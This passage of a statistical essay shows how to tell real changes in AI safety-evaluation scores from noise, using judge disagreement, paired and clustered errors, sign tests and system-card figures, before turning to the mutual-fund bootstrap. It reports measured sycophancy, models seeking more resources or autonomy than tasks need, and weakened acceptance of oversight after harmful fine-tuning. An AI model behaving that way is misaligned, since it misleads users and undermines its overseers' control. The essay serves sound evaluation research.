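Flips no longer cancel out when most of them go in the same direction, which can happen when the judge changes. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. Llama labeled 2,520 responses as refusals that Claude labeled as partial or full compliance, while the reverse happened only 203 times. The judges disagreed about whether a response was a refusal in fewer than 8% of cases, but the refusal rate was 87.0% with Llama and 80.4% with Claude. An evaluator who switched judges between model versions could easily mistake this difference for a regression.

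Flips can also lean in one direction without visibly changing the average. Kadadekar tested whether it matters which other requests share a batch with a harmful one. The average refusal rate did not change detectably, but the test could only have detected a change of 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 flips, 28 went in the unsafe direction. Chance would almost never produce such a lopsided split if the flips were independent, but they may not be, because some may involve the same prompt under different conditions. In the 15-model study, more flips went towards refusal (159) than towards compliance (81). Batching does not seem to make models less safe in general, but an evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed both patterns. Counting the flips in each direction as well takes little extra work.

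Flips between refusal and compliance can matter even when they cancel out in the average, because users may be able to try again. A model that refuses a request 95% of the time has a 40% chance of complying at least once in ten attempts. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt with at least one compliant response, and for the median combination he expected the first one after two attempts. Repeated runs therefore matter more for claims about what a determined user can obtain than for claims about the average refusal rate.

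### Automated audits and agent tests

Some newer safety tests replace the fixed prompt with a conversation, so chance can affect the result at more points. In Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, an auditor model questions the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript on 38 dimensions. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, ran Petri ten times on eight scenarios. They tested ordinary Qwen models and copies they had modified to remove the tendency to refuse.

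The "concerning" dimension is scored from 1 to 10. For the ordinary models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by 0.38 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.04. For the copies without refusals, the difference fell from 0.62 points with one run to 0.07 with nine.

We can learn very little about Petri from this improvement, because the nine runs are among the ten that make up the reference. Leaving out one run of ten moves the average by exactly one-ninth of that run's distance from it, so the deviation would have shrunk by a factor of nine on any test, however noisy. A more useful figure is the distance from the average over endless runs, which shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Estimated from the single-run figure, this distance would be roughly 0.13 steps after nine runs, about three times the published deviation. That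 is still small next to the difference of about one step between the ordinary models and the copies, so ten runs are enough for this comparison, but they may not be enough to compare two successive versions that differ by a few tenths of a step. Other dimensions are noisier. A single run was off by 1.47 steps on the hallucinated input dimension, which converged most slowly.

A case study in the same paper comes closer to a version comparison. Gautam and colleagues used their own audit tool, SimpleAudit, to test four sizes of a Norwegian model called Borealis, with 36 scenarios and ten runs per size. The average safety score rose from 42.3% at 12 billion parameters to 43.7% at 27 billion. Individual runs had standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 points, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages was √((4.4² + 5.0²) / 10), or about 2.1 points. The 1.4-point gain could easily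 be chance, but the 14.4-point gain from 4 to 12 billion parameters is too large to be easily explained that way. With a single run of each model, a difference would have needed to exceed about 13 points to be significant.

These were small or medium-sized open models, but run-to-run variation also appears in much newer ones. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tests whether agents achieve the outcome a user wants, and repeats the full evaluation three times for GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 64 tasks, the standard deviations of the scores ranged from 1.0 to 4.3 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but if it is 3 points, two single runs of the same model would typically differ by about 4 points. The paper reports effects of at least 15.7 points, so this noise does not undermine its conclusions, but it could easily be larger than the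 changes of one to three points that fill most of OpenAI's table.

### Honesty tests

Repeated runs of honesty tests are harder to find. Most concern sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports three runs each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on questions that contain a false assumption. Two runs of the same model agreed on 93.6% of responses for Llama and 92.4% for Qwen. The paper reasonably calls this high consistency, though about 7% of responses changed between runs. If the labels were pass or fail, that rate would typically make two runs of a 200-item test differ by √(0.07 / 200), or about 1.9 percentage points. The paper did not run this check on the benchmark's other two scenarios.

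Running a sycophancy test at temperature 0 can hide the behaviour altogether. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that a model that gives in to an objection 20% of the time will usually stand firm in its most probable answer. A test at temperature 0 would then show no sycophancy. If the next version gave in 40% of the time, the score might still be zero. They therefore collected 20 answers per item from each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at temperature 0.7.

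The main finding was that the wording of the user's objection changed results by much more than the run-to-run differences above. SycEval, an existing benchmark, had reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than after. But in the milder forms of the test, only the early objection named a specific alternative answer. Naming one made models follow the user more often, by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points depending on the model and set-up. When both objections named an answer, the original result reversed in three of five cases.

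Repeated runs of honesty judges again suggest that individual verdicts are less stable than overall results. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation for one response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores tracked the intended level of sycophancy equally well at every temperature. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of medical hallucinations, GPT-4.1 regraded the same answers on another day. Some individual comparisons changed, but the overall results did not differ significantly. None of these studies repeats a deception test such as MASK, so they are at best an indirect guide to how much its scores vary.

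### Training seeds

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* provides the most detailed evidence here on differences between training seeds. One small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds. The test had 440 prompts, so answer noise would give each score a standard error of at most 0.02. Five equally harmful models would rarely span 0.09, which suggests that the seeds produced models with different true scores. However, this was the most extreme of many combinations of model, data and training length, and a typical gap would be smaller.

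Such gaps can change a study's conclusion. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models were slightly more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model could have concluded the opposite. Fine-tuned models also varied more than the original ones across repeats of the same test, so an error estimate from the original model may be too small for the fine-tuned one.

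These results come from two open models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service made it less harmful instead of more, perhaps because OpenAI had built in safeguards. The seed effects may therefore differ in size in commercial models.

### Does noise make safety methods impossible to compare?

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that noise and inconsistent methods sometimes make it impossible to fairly compare attacks on models, or defences against them. Common datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

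Apparently minor choices in how a test is run also matter. The same attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded between 71% and 85% of the time across several reasonable versions of the chat format, the numerical precision and the filter for unusable characters. Without the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation, its success rate fell to 47%. In a separate comparison of two popular judges on more than five million responses, the success rates differed by up to 25 points for particular attacks and 24 points for particular models.

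The repeated-run data support only part of this argument. Answer noise makes it very hard to measure small differences on small datasets. If two versions were as variable as Larsen's Llama model, a single run of each on 150 prompts would have to show a difference of about 6 points to stand out from answer noise, even if item noise cancelled completely. But a defence that reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 10% would stand out even on 50 prompts. In a section on opposing views, Beyer and colleagues concede that small datasets can reveal large effects with far fewer resources. They also acknowledge that machine learning has often advanced despite flawed measurements.

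Differences in set-up are a stronger argument for their position, because repeating a test does not reduce them. They make results from different papers very hard to compare. A developer comparing two versions of its own model has less of this problem, since it can use the same prompts, settings and judge for both.

Even when both versions are tested with the same set-up, that set-up can favour one of them. Gupta and colleagues moved an instruction about the format of the answer from the user's objection to the original question, with slightly different wording. On the same 36 items, Qwen 2.5 3B then gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often, and Qwen 3 4B 7.8 points less often. The items were few and the models small, but the difference between the two shifts was statistically significant. In Beyer and colleagues' comparison of two judges, the gap between the judges varied considerably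 even among four models derived from the same original, which roughly resemble a developer's successive versions. A developer can check for this problem by repeating the comparison with a second judge and a differently worded prompt. If the difference between versions changes sign, more runs of the original test will not settle which version is safer.

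## Testing one difference between two versions

Suppose a developer has given two versions the same prompts, settings and judge, and their scores differ. If the test is large, the developer can divide the difference by its standard error to get a *z*-score. The difference is significant at the conventional 5% level if the *z*-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The right standard error depends on whether both versions answered the same items and whether the items are independent.

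### Three standard errors

The unpaired formula needs only the standard errors of the two scores, SE₁ and SE₂:

SE(unpaired) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

An unpaired test applies when the two versions answered separate samples of items. Readers of a system card usually have to use it even when both versions answered the same items, because they have two scores with margins of error and no results for individual items.

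When both versions answered the same *n* items, the paired formula is better. Let *dᵢ* be the new version's score on item *i* minus the old version's, averaged over runs if there were several, and let *d̄* be the average of these differences. Then

SE(paired) = √( Σ(*dᵢ* − *d̄*)² / (*n*(*n* − 1)) ).

Miller shows that the paired standard error equals √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* SE₁SE₂), where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' item scores. Two versions of one model tend to do worse on the same items, so *r* is usually positive and the paired error is smaller than the unpaired one. If developers published *r*, as Miller recommends, readers could do the paired calculation themselves.

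The clustered formula is for items that come in groups, such as translations of one request. It adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE(clustered) = √( Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (*dᵢ* − *d̄*))² ) / *n*.

If the items in a group rise and fall together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel and the result is close to that of the paired formula.

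The choice of formula can change the conclusion. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, consisting of 200 harmful requests, each in five languages. The refusal rate rises from 80% to 83% because 65 items change from compliance to refusal and 35 change the other way. Suppose also that each version either refuses a request in all five languages or complies in all five.

| Formula | Standard error (points) | *z* | Significant? |
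|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 1.7 | 1.7 | No |
| Paired | 1.0 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Paired and clustered | 2.2 | 1.3 | No |

The clustered result is correct. Only 20 separate requests changed, 13 for the better and 7 for the worse, and chance could easily produce that split. In a real test the languages would agree only partly, so the correct standard error would be between 1.0 and 2.2 points.

### A small gain on a large test

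Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 on harmful requests in English. The harmless response rate rose from 97.27% (± 0.43) to 98.76% (± 0.29), a gain of 1.49 points. Anthropic does not define the ± sign. If it marks a 95% confidence interval, the standard error of the difference is √(0.43² + 0.29²) / 1.96, or 0.26 points, and *z* is about 5.6. If it marks one standard error, *z* is about 2.9.

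The gain is significant either way, but the meaning of ± would matter for a closer result, and other numbers in the same document help to settle it. When *k* of *n* answers are refusals, the refusal rate is *k*/*n* and its standard error is about √*k*/*n*, so the standard error can't be larger than the rate if there was at least one refusal. Anthropic reports refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.13% (± 0.15) and 0.04% (± 0.10). Both margins are larger than their rates, so they must be wider than one standard error. They are most likely 95% intervals, since the error bars in the document's figures carry that label. The second margin is too wide even for the usual 95% formula, so Anthropic may have used a method designed for rates near zero.

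If the margins are 95% intervals, Anthropic collected roughly 2,750 to 2,800 answers from each version both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Both versions therefore probably faced the same set of requests. The overall margins match a calculation that treats the two modes as independent. If the same requests appeared in both modes, those margins are somewhat too small, but *z* would still be about 4 even if the sampling errors in the two modes were perfectly correlated. Opus 4.1 really did give fewer harmful responses on this test, with a failure rate less than half that of Opus 4 (1.24% against 2.73%).

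Clustering is a more serious concern for another result in the addendum. Anthropic's automated audit produced 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, four from each of 290 starting instructions. Conversations that start from the same instruction are likely to go similarly, so an evaluator calculating a standard error for the difference between two models should treat the 290 instructions as the independent units.

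### The sign test

These formulas rely on the central limit theorem, by which an average over many independent items roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when a score is close to 0% or 100%, because the result depends on a handful of items. If a model refuses all 53 harmful requests in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true refusal rate had to be 100%. But a model that fails 5.5% of the time would get a perfect score in about one run in 20.

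The exact sign test avoids this problem by counting only the items that changed. If the two versions are equally safe, each change is equally likely to be for the better or for the worse, like a coin toss. Let *f* be the number of items that changed and *m* the number that changed in the more common direction. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven,

*p* = 2 × P(at least *m* heads in *f* tosses),

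with a maximum of 1. If all the changes go one way, this is 1/2^(*f* − 1), or 0.125 for four changes, and significance takes at least six, as in the earlier estimate for nonviolent illicit behaviour. With ten changes, a split of nine to one is significant and a split of eight to two is not. The test still assumes that the items are independent, so in the example with five languages an evaluator should count requests. A split of 13 to 7 gives a p-value of 0.26.

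The missing number of prompts matters for interpreting the largest unexplained drop in OpenAI's April table, from 100% for GPT-5.4 to 92.5% for GPT-5.5 on extremism. Later scores suggest what that number was. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, contains six scores in the same category: 94.3% three times, 92.5% twice and 90.6% once. These match 50, 49 and 48 correct out of 53, and no smaller set would fit. This inference relies on rounded numbers and assumes that the set stayed the same size between April and August.

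With 53 prompts, 92.5% means four failures. GPT-5.4 had none, so all four changes were for the worse, and the p-value is 0.125, which is not significant. The usual formulas would have made the drop look significant, because both the paired and unpaired versions give a *z* of about 2.1 and a p-value of about 0.04.

A set of 106 prompts would fit the scores equally well, but it would mean eight failures and a p-value of 0.008. The conclusion therefore depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI could publish. The smaller set is more likely, because with 106 prompts every one of these models would have to have failed an even number of them.

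If there were 53 prompts, this decline could well be among the majority that OpenAI said were not significant. But the test was too small for that to be very reassuring. After a perfect score, the next version would have to fail six prompts, a drop of 11 points, for the difference to be significant. If GPT-5.5's true failure rate were 7.5%, a test of this size would detect the decline only about 21% of the time.

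### How recent system cards report uncertainty

In August, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to the previous ChatGPT model in every category of disallowed content except gore, where the score fell from 82.7% to 76.5%, and sexual content, where it fell from 97.0% to 91.4%. It also reported a significant decline on simulated conversations about self-harm, from 96.7% to 90.1%, although it saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users. Naming these exceptions makes the report much more informative than the April statement, but the safety tables still lack intervals and item counts. For a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI describes a drop from 98.2% to 93.0% on extremist images as having "low statistical significance", which could mean a p-value just below 0.05 or one well above it. OpenAI's margins of error for GPT-6 Astra in September are 95% confidence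 intervals, but they cover only a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

Anthropic prints a margin beside most of its rates, but its summaries can make a clear change sound like noise. In July, it reported a harmless response rate of 96.34% (± 0.16) for Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt (the model's standing instructions), compared with 97.46% (± 0.13) for Opus 4.8. It called the new rate "slightly below that of recent models" and described the two models' overall safety performance as broadly comparable.

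If the margins are 95% intervals, the drop is more than ten standard errors. The margins may treat the seven language versions of each request as independent, but even if all seven always had the same result, the drop would be about four standard errors. The failure rate rose by 44%, from 2.54% to 3.66%. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to overly detailed answers about illegal substances and disordered eating. In September, Anthropic again summarized the result in words, writing that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful requests "somewhat more often than recent Claude models".

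Both developers appear to retest older models, at least sometimes. Anthropic says earlier models' results differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates to the tests. In OpenAI's April and September cards, the retested model may be a later version than the one originally released.

Retesting the older model alongside the new one makes comparisons within one card much more reliable than comparisons between cards. In July, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.51% for Fable 5 on its consumer site. The September card for Fable 5.1 lists Fable 5 at 99.54%. The difference probably isn't due to chance alone, and the prompts, the judge or the system prompt may have changed. A reader who compared Fable 5.1's 99.53% with the July score would see an improvement of about one point, but the two models' scores in the September card differ by only 0.01 points.

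### What a test could have missed

The minimum detectable change for the usual 80% power is 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true change were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall below the threshold half the time by chance. A true change 0.84 standard errors larger will produce a significant result 80% of the time. The minimum detectable change is 3.2 standard errors for 90% power and 3.6 for 95%.

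An evaluator can use this to plan a test. Miller gives a formula for the minimum detectable change in a paired comparison, which at 80% power becomes

2.8 × √( (*ω*² + *σ*₁²/*K*₁ + *σ*₂²/*K*₂) / *n* ).

Here *ω*² is the variance across items of the true difference between the versions, *σ*₁² and *σ*₂² are the two versions' answer variances, and *K*₁ and *K*₂ are the numbers of runs. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 items, increasing the runs from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable change from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More runs would help little, because the minimum would stay above 6.6 points however many were added. In another example, detecting a 3-point change takes 969 items even with no answer noise. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 items.

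After the test, an equivalence bound describes how large a change could have gone undetected. It is the smallest range centered on zero that contains the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the measured difference. If a score rises by 0.5 points with a standard error of 1 point, the interval runs from −1.1 to 2.1, so the bound is ±2.1 points. Statisticians use a 90% interval because they allow a 5% chance of error for each of two claims, that the score did not rise by more than the bound and that it did not fall by more than the bound.

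A difference can be significant and still have a small equivalence bound. On Anthropic's consumer site, Opus 5 scored 98.54% (± 0.14) and Opus 4.8 scored 98.79% (± 0.09). If these are 95% intervals and the items are independent, *z* is about −2.9, so the decline is significant, but the bound is only ±0.4 points. In the extremism test, four failures in 53 prompts are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 16%, so a non-significant result does not rule out a very large decline. A developer who wants to claim that two versions are equally safe should decide in advance how large a change would matter, and then show that the equivalence bound is smaller.

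### A test with known changes

Researchers rarely know the true difference between two versions, so it is hard to check whether these methods work. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, avoided this problem by deliberately changing two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase.

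One set of 30 questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needed. Another 30 tested whether it accepted human oversight. Each of these questions came in six wordings. A third set had 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, with one wording each. A larger Llama model judged the answers.

Kaplan began with a null test, which compares a model with itself. Each of 40 configurations answered everything twice, so the true difference between the two samples was zero. At the 5% level, about two of the 40 comparisons should have been significant by chance. Two were significant for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests, which suggests that the error estimates were about right. The two self-interest scores for the same model typically differed by about 3 points, so a developer without a null test could easily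 mistake a difference of this size for a real change.

A null test checks only the kinds of noise that vary between the two samples. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points. Some of the later comparisons also used different servers, and their intervals do not account for this variation.

The smallest change Kaplan could detect with 80% power depended heavily on the model and the test:

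| Model and setting | Self-interest (points) | Harmful requests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 19.6–20.5 |

With reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers varied little. Llama gave it about 63% of the time, which made its score noisier. To detect a 5-point change in the noisier settings, Kaplan would have needed between 50 and 140 questions instead of 30.

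The harmful-request test was much less sensitive than the self-interest test, even though it had more questions. It produced only 70 answers per version over two samples, compared with 360 for the self-interest test. The extra wordings and samples helped because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, while the judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2–16% of the variability.

Wordings of the same question are still not independent, which tripled the variance in the most extreme comparison. Kaplan therefore calculated intervals by repeatedly drawing whole questions, with all their wordings, from the original set. This has much the same effect as the clustered formula.

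Detecting a difference in rare behaviour takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per model. Some well-known evaluations in this area use only eight questions, and extra runs cannot make up for having so few.

### Harmful training with reasoning on and off

To create changes of different sizes, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The comparison model had the same amount of training on the same questions, but with only correct answers. Training on correct answers alone lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points, and Qwen's by 31 points with reasoning off. In a comparison with the original model, these declines would have looked like an effect of the harmful answers.

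The table shows how far the self-interest score moved from that of the comparison model, in percentage points:

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the answers were harmful, but the same models became steadily worse as the harmful share increased with reasoning off. At a harmful share of 75%, the two settings differed by far more than any noise Kaplan measured. The models' medical advice followed a similar pattern. At the same share, 2% of Qwen's answers to new medical questions were harmful with reasoning on, and 42% with reasoning off.

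A low equivalence bound can be correct and still mislead, because it applies only to the setting the evaluator tested. With reasoning on, the 75% model had a bound of ±3 points on self-interest, which seems to show that the training did almost no harm. But many businesses shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, and the bound does not cover those settings.

Even for that setting, ±3 points may be too optimistic. When a model used up its text allowance before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. In a separate experiment, he cut off the reasoning at 4,096 tokens (fragments of text) and made the model answer. The 75% model then scored 4.4 points lower than the comparison model, a significant difference. The longest chains of reasoning may have been the most likely to end badly, in which case discarding them hid part of the change.

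It is unclear why reasoning hid the change. About 256 tokens of reasoning removed most of the difference at 75%. Filling the same space with dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to remove some of the difference, though that result is less certain. Kaplan suggests that training on direct answers may have mainly affected direct answers, or that reasoning lets the model's original safety training take effect. Part of the explanation is that reasoning pushes every model close to a perfect score, where differences are hard to see, but this could not account for a gap of around 30 points.

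Larger models may not behave the same way, and most proportions of harmful data were tested with only one training run. But developers could easily check this by reporting results with and without reasoning separately. Anthropic combines the two for Opus 5 when there is no system prompt. If they had equal weight, a decline that occurred only with reasoning off would appear half as large in the combined score.

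### A small gain can hide large changes

Averaging over different kinds of questions can also hide a change. In a preliminary experiment covering seven safety traits, Kaplan found that entirely harmful training lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was not significant, but the score for one trait, self-interest, fell by about 18 points.

Changes on individual items can cancel in the same way. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two pairs of small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

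To find out where performance had changed, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether an individual patient has improved. The index divides the change on one question by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. By this measure, Qwen 3 was better than its predecessor on 306 questions and worse on 254. These changes largely cancelled out, leaving the overall gain. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects but became worse at law, so its higher average was a poor reason to choose it for legal work.

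The exact counts may be off because Cacioli used one standard error for every question in a pair, including the many that both models always got right or always got wrong. This makes the threshold too low for questions of medium difficulty. A change of two answers in ten counts as reliable, but a question that both versions get right half the time would show a change at least that large about 50% of the time by chance.

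But many of the changes were too large for this to explain. Among the questions that Cacioli classified as changed for Qwen, the median shift was nine answers in ten. He also randomly swapped the version labels, and found that Qwen became worse on no more questions than such swaps could produce. This result does not show that the declines are noise, because swapping labels turns a decline into an improvement of the same size, so the check mainly tests whether one direction of change is more common than the other.

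Large changes in both directions also make the average harder to measure. The paired standard error grows with the variation in item differences, so two versions that behave very differently need a larger test than two nearly identical versions with the same score gap.

Cacioli's questions tested knowledge, and nobody has shown that refusals change as much between versions as the answers to those questions. If they do, a model with a slightly higher refusal rate could still help with many harmful requests that its predecessor refused. Developers who run a paired test already have data they can use to look for these requests, but one answer per item doesn't identify them reliably. For the Llama pair, comparing single answers at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that Cacioli classified as reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were on questions he classified as unchanged.

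## Could all the observed changes be luck? The bootstrap test from fund research

Testing one difference at a time does not show whether a whole set of differences, such as the nine in OpenAI's April table, is more extreme than luck would produce. Finance researchers answer the same question about mutual funds with the bootstrap. This method recalculates a statistic on many random samples from the data to estimate how much it varies by chance.

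### Alpha

A high return is weak evidence of a fund manager's skill. A fund that invests in small companies, for example, will do well whenever small companies do. Researchers therefore compare each fund with passive portfolios, which hold broad groups of shares without trying to pick winners. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, used a regression of this form on monthly returns:

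*Rₜ* = *a* + *b* × marketₜ + *s* × sizeₜ + *h* × valueₜ + *m* × momentumₜ + *eₜ*.

*Rₜ* is the fund's return in month *t* minus the return of Treasury bills, and "market" is the stock market's return minus the same bill return. "Size" is the return of small companies minus that of large ones. "Value" is the return of shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounting value minus that of expensive ones, and "momentum" is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The slopes *b*, *s*, *h* and *m* describe the mix of passive portfolios that best matches the variation in the fund's returns, and *eₜ* is the part of each month's return that this mix does not explain. A simpler three-factor version leaves out momentum.

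The intercept *a* estimates the fund's alpha, its average return beyond that of the comparable passive mix. Suppose a fund earned 0.9% a month more than Treasury bills, with a slope of 1 on the market and 0.4 on value. In Fama and French's data, the market factor averaged 0.64% a month and the value factor 0.40%. A passive investor with the same mix would have earned 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.80%, so the fund's alpha is 0.10% a month, or 1.2% a year.

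That would be very hard to tell apart from luck, because the typical standard error of a fund's alpha was 3.4% a year. Dividing the alpha by its standard error gives a t-statistic, which works much like the *z*-score of a version comparison. Here, the t-statistic is less than 0.4.

Fama and French studied 3,156 funds. If none of the managers had any skill, about 32 funds would typically have had t-statistics above 2.45, which for a fund with the usual standard error means beating its benchmark by 8% a year. An investor who looked at only one of these funds would probably conclude that its manager was skilled.

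### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap estimates what the ranking of all these funds would look like if every alpha came from luck. In Fama and French's version, the procedure is:

1. Run the regression for each fund, and record its alpha and t-statistic.
2. Subtract the estimated alpha from each of the fund's monthly returns. The returns rise and fall as before, but the fund's alpha is now exactly zero.
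3. Draw 273 months at random from the 273 months in the data, with replacement, so that some months appear several times and others not at all. Use the same months for every fund and for the passive portfolios.
4. Run the regressions again on the drawn months, and rank the funds by their new t-statistics. Any alpha that appears now is luck.
5. Repeat the draw 10,000 times, and compare the real ranking with the simulated ones.

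If the 95th percentile of the real t-statistics (the value that 95% of funds fall below) is higher than in almost all simulations, luck is a poor explanation for the best funds' results. Researchers rank funds by t-statistic rather than alpha because short-lived or high-risk funds often have extreme alphas by chance.

It may seem odd that this can detect skill without identifying a single skilled manager. *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes*, from the economist John Cochrane's website, explain it with an extreme case. One manager earns exactly 5% every period, and another loses exactly 5%. After we subtract each manager's average, nothing is left to resample, so every simulated alpha is zero. Luck could not have produced the difference between them. More generally, if luck is independent of skill,

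variance of estimated alphas = variance of true alphas + variance due to luck.

The bootstrap estimates the last term. If the estimated alphas vary by more than that, some of the variation is real. *Fama and French Mutual Funds notes* calculates from Fama and French's percentiles that the t-statistics had a standard deviation of 1.32, compared with 1.18 in the simulations. The difference between the squares of these two numbers implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 for the part that is not luck.

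### Two studies, two answers

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2006) introduced the bootstrap to this debate in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, using data on US funds from 1975 to 2002. Among 1,788 funds with at least five years of data, they expected luck to produce nine with an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but found 29. They concluded that a sizable minority of managers picked stocks well enough to more than cover their costs.

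Fama and French reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with data from 1984 to 2006. The table shows their results for the three-factor model:

| Percentile of funds | Simulated t-statistic | Real, after costs | Simulations with a lower value (%) | Real, before costs | Simulations with a lower value (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | 0.1 | −2.19 | 4.2 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 38.9 |
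| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 8.2 | 1.59 | 90.0 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 30.6 | 2.04 | 92.1 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 57.4 | 3.03 | 96.7 |

The simulations set alpha to zero after costs, so every simulated manager has just enough skill to cover their costs. Real funds did worse than simulated ones almost everywhere in the ranking. Even at the 90th percentile, where real funds had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3% a year, only 8% of simulations gave a lower value. The top 2% or so did about as well as their simulated counterparts. Fama and French suggest that this group mixes a few skilled managers with unskilled ones who were very lucky. When they added momentum to the benchmark, the real values were below the simulated averages for this group too.

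Before costs, the real t-statistics were more spread out than the simulated ones in both directions, which suggests that some managers add value and others destroy it. This evidence is weaker than it appears. In the four-factor version, none of the upper percentiles that Fama and French report for their full sample exceeded its simulated counterpart in 95% or more of the simulations. They also examined many percentiles at once, and they describe their inferences as "somewhat informal".

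To estimate how much skill there is, Fama and French repeated the simulations with known amounts of it. They gave each fund a true alpha drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and varied the curve's standard deviation from 0 to 2% a year. A standard deviation of about 1.25% reproduced the tails of the real ranking before costs. With that much skill, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year, and about one in 40 has a true alpha above 2.5%. The plausible range for the standard deviation was 0.75% to 1.75%, but they accepted a 20% chance of error at each end, much looser than the usual standard.

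### Why they disagree

The two studies resampled the data differently. Kosowski and colleagues drew each fund's unexplained returns separately, so one fund's simulated history might use March 1987 where another's uses June 1995. They also kept the passive portfolios' returns in their historical order. Fama and French drew the same months for all the funds and the passive portfolios.

Funds often get lucky together. If many hold the same technology stocks, and the benchmark does not fully account for that, a good month for technology raises all their alphas. Joint resampling preserves these shared swings, while separate resampling scatters them across different months for different funds, so they tend to cancel. The simulated rankings then vary too little, so ordinary shared luck looks like skill.

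Even a weak correlation between funds can make results vary much more from one simulation to the next. In the 2005 working version of their paper, Kosowski and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.09 between funds' unexplained returns. If 1,788 funds were independent, the 95th percentile of their t-statistics would typically vary by about 0.05 between simulations. If one shared influence gave every pair of funds a correlation of 0.09, that percentile would typically vary by about √0.09, or 0.3.

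Fama and French repeated the test for 1975 to 2002 using Kosowski and colleagues' rules for selecting funds. The real 95th percentile was 0.28 above the simulated average. That is more than five times the typical variation for independent funds, but less than the typical variation for funds with a shared influence. The rough calculation with a shared influence implies that 82% of simulations should fall below the real value, which matches what Fama and French found. Such a close match is partly coincidence, since real funds share many influences, but the example shows how resampling funds separately can make an unremarkable result look decisive.

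Fund selection and the period also mattered. The next table changes one feature at a time, for returns after costs and the four-factor benchmark:

| Test | Simulations below the real 95th percentile (%) |
|---|---|
| Kosowski and colleagues' original | more than 99 |
| Same period and selection rules, months drawn jointly | 82 |
| Fama and French's selection rules as well | 68 |
| 1984–2006 instead of 1975–2002 as well | 24 |

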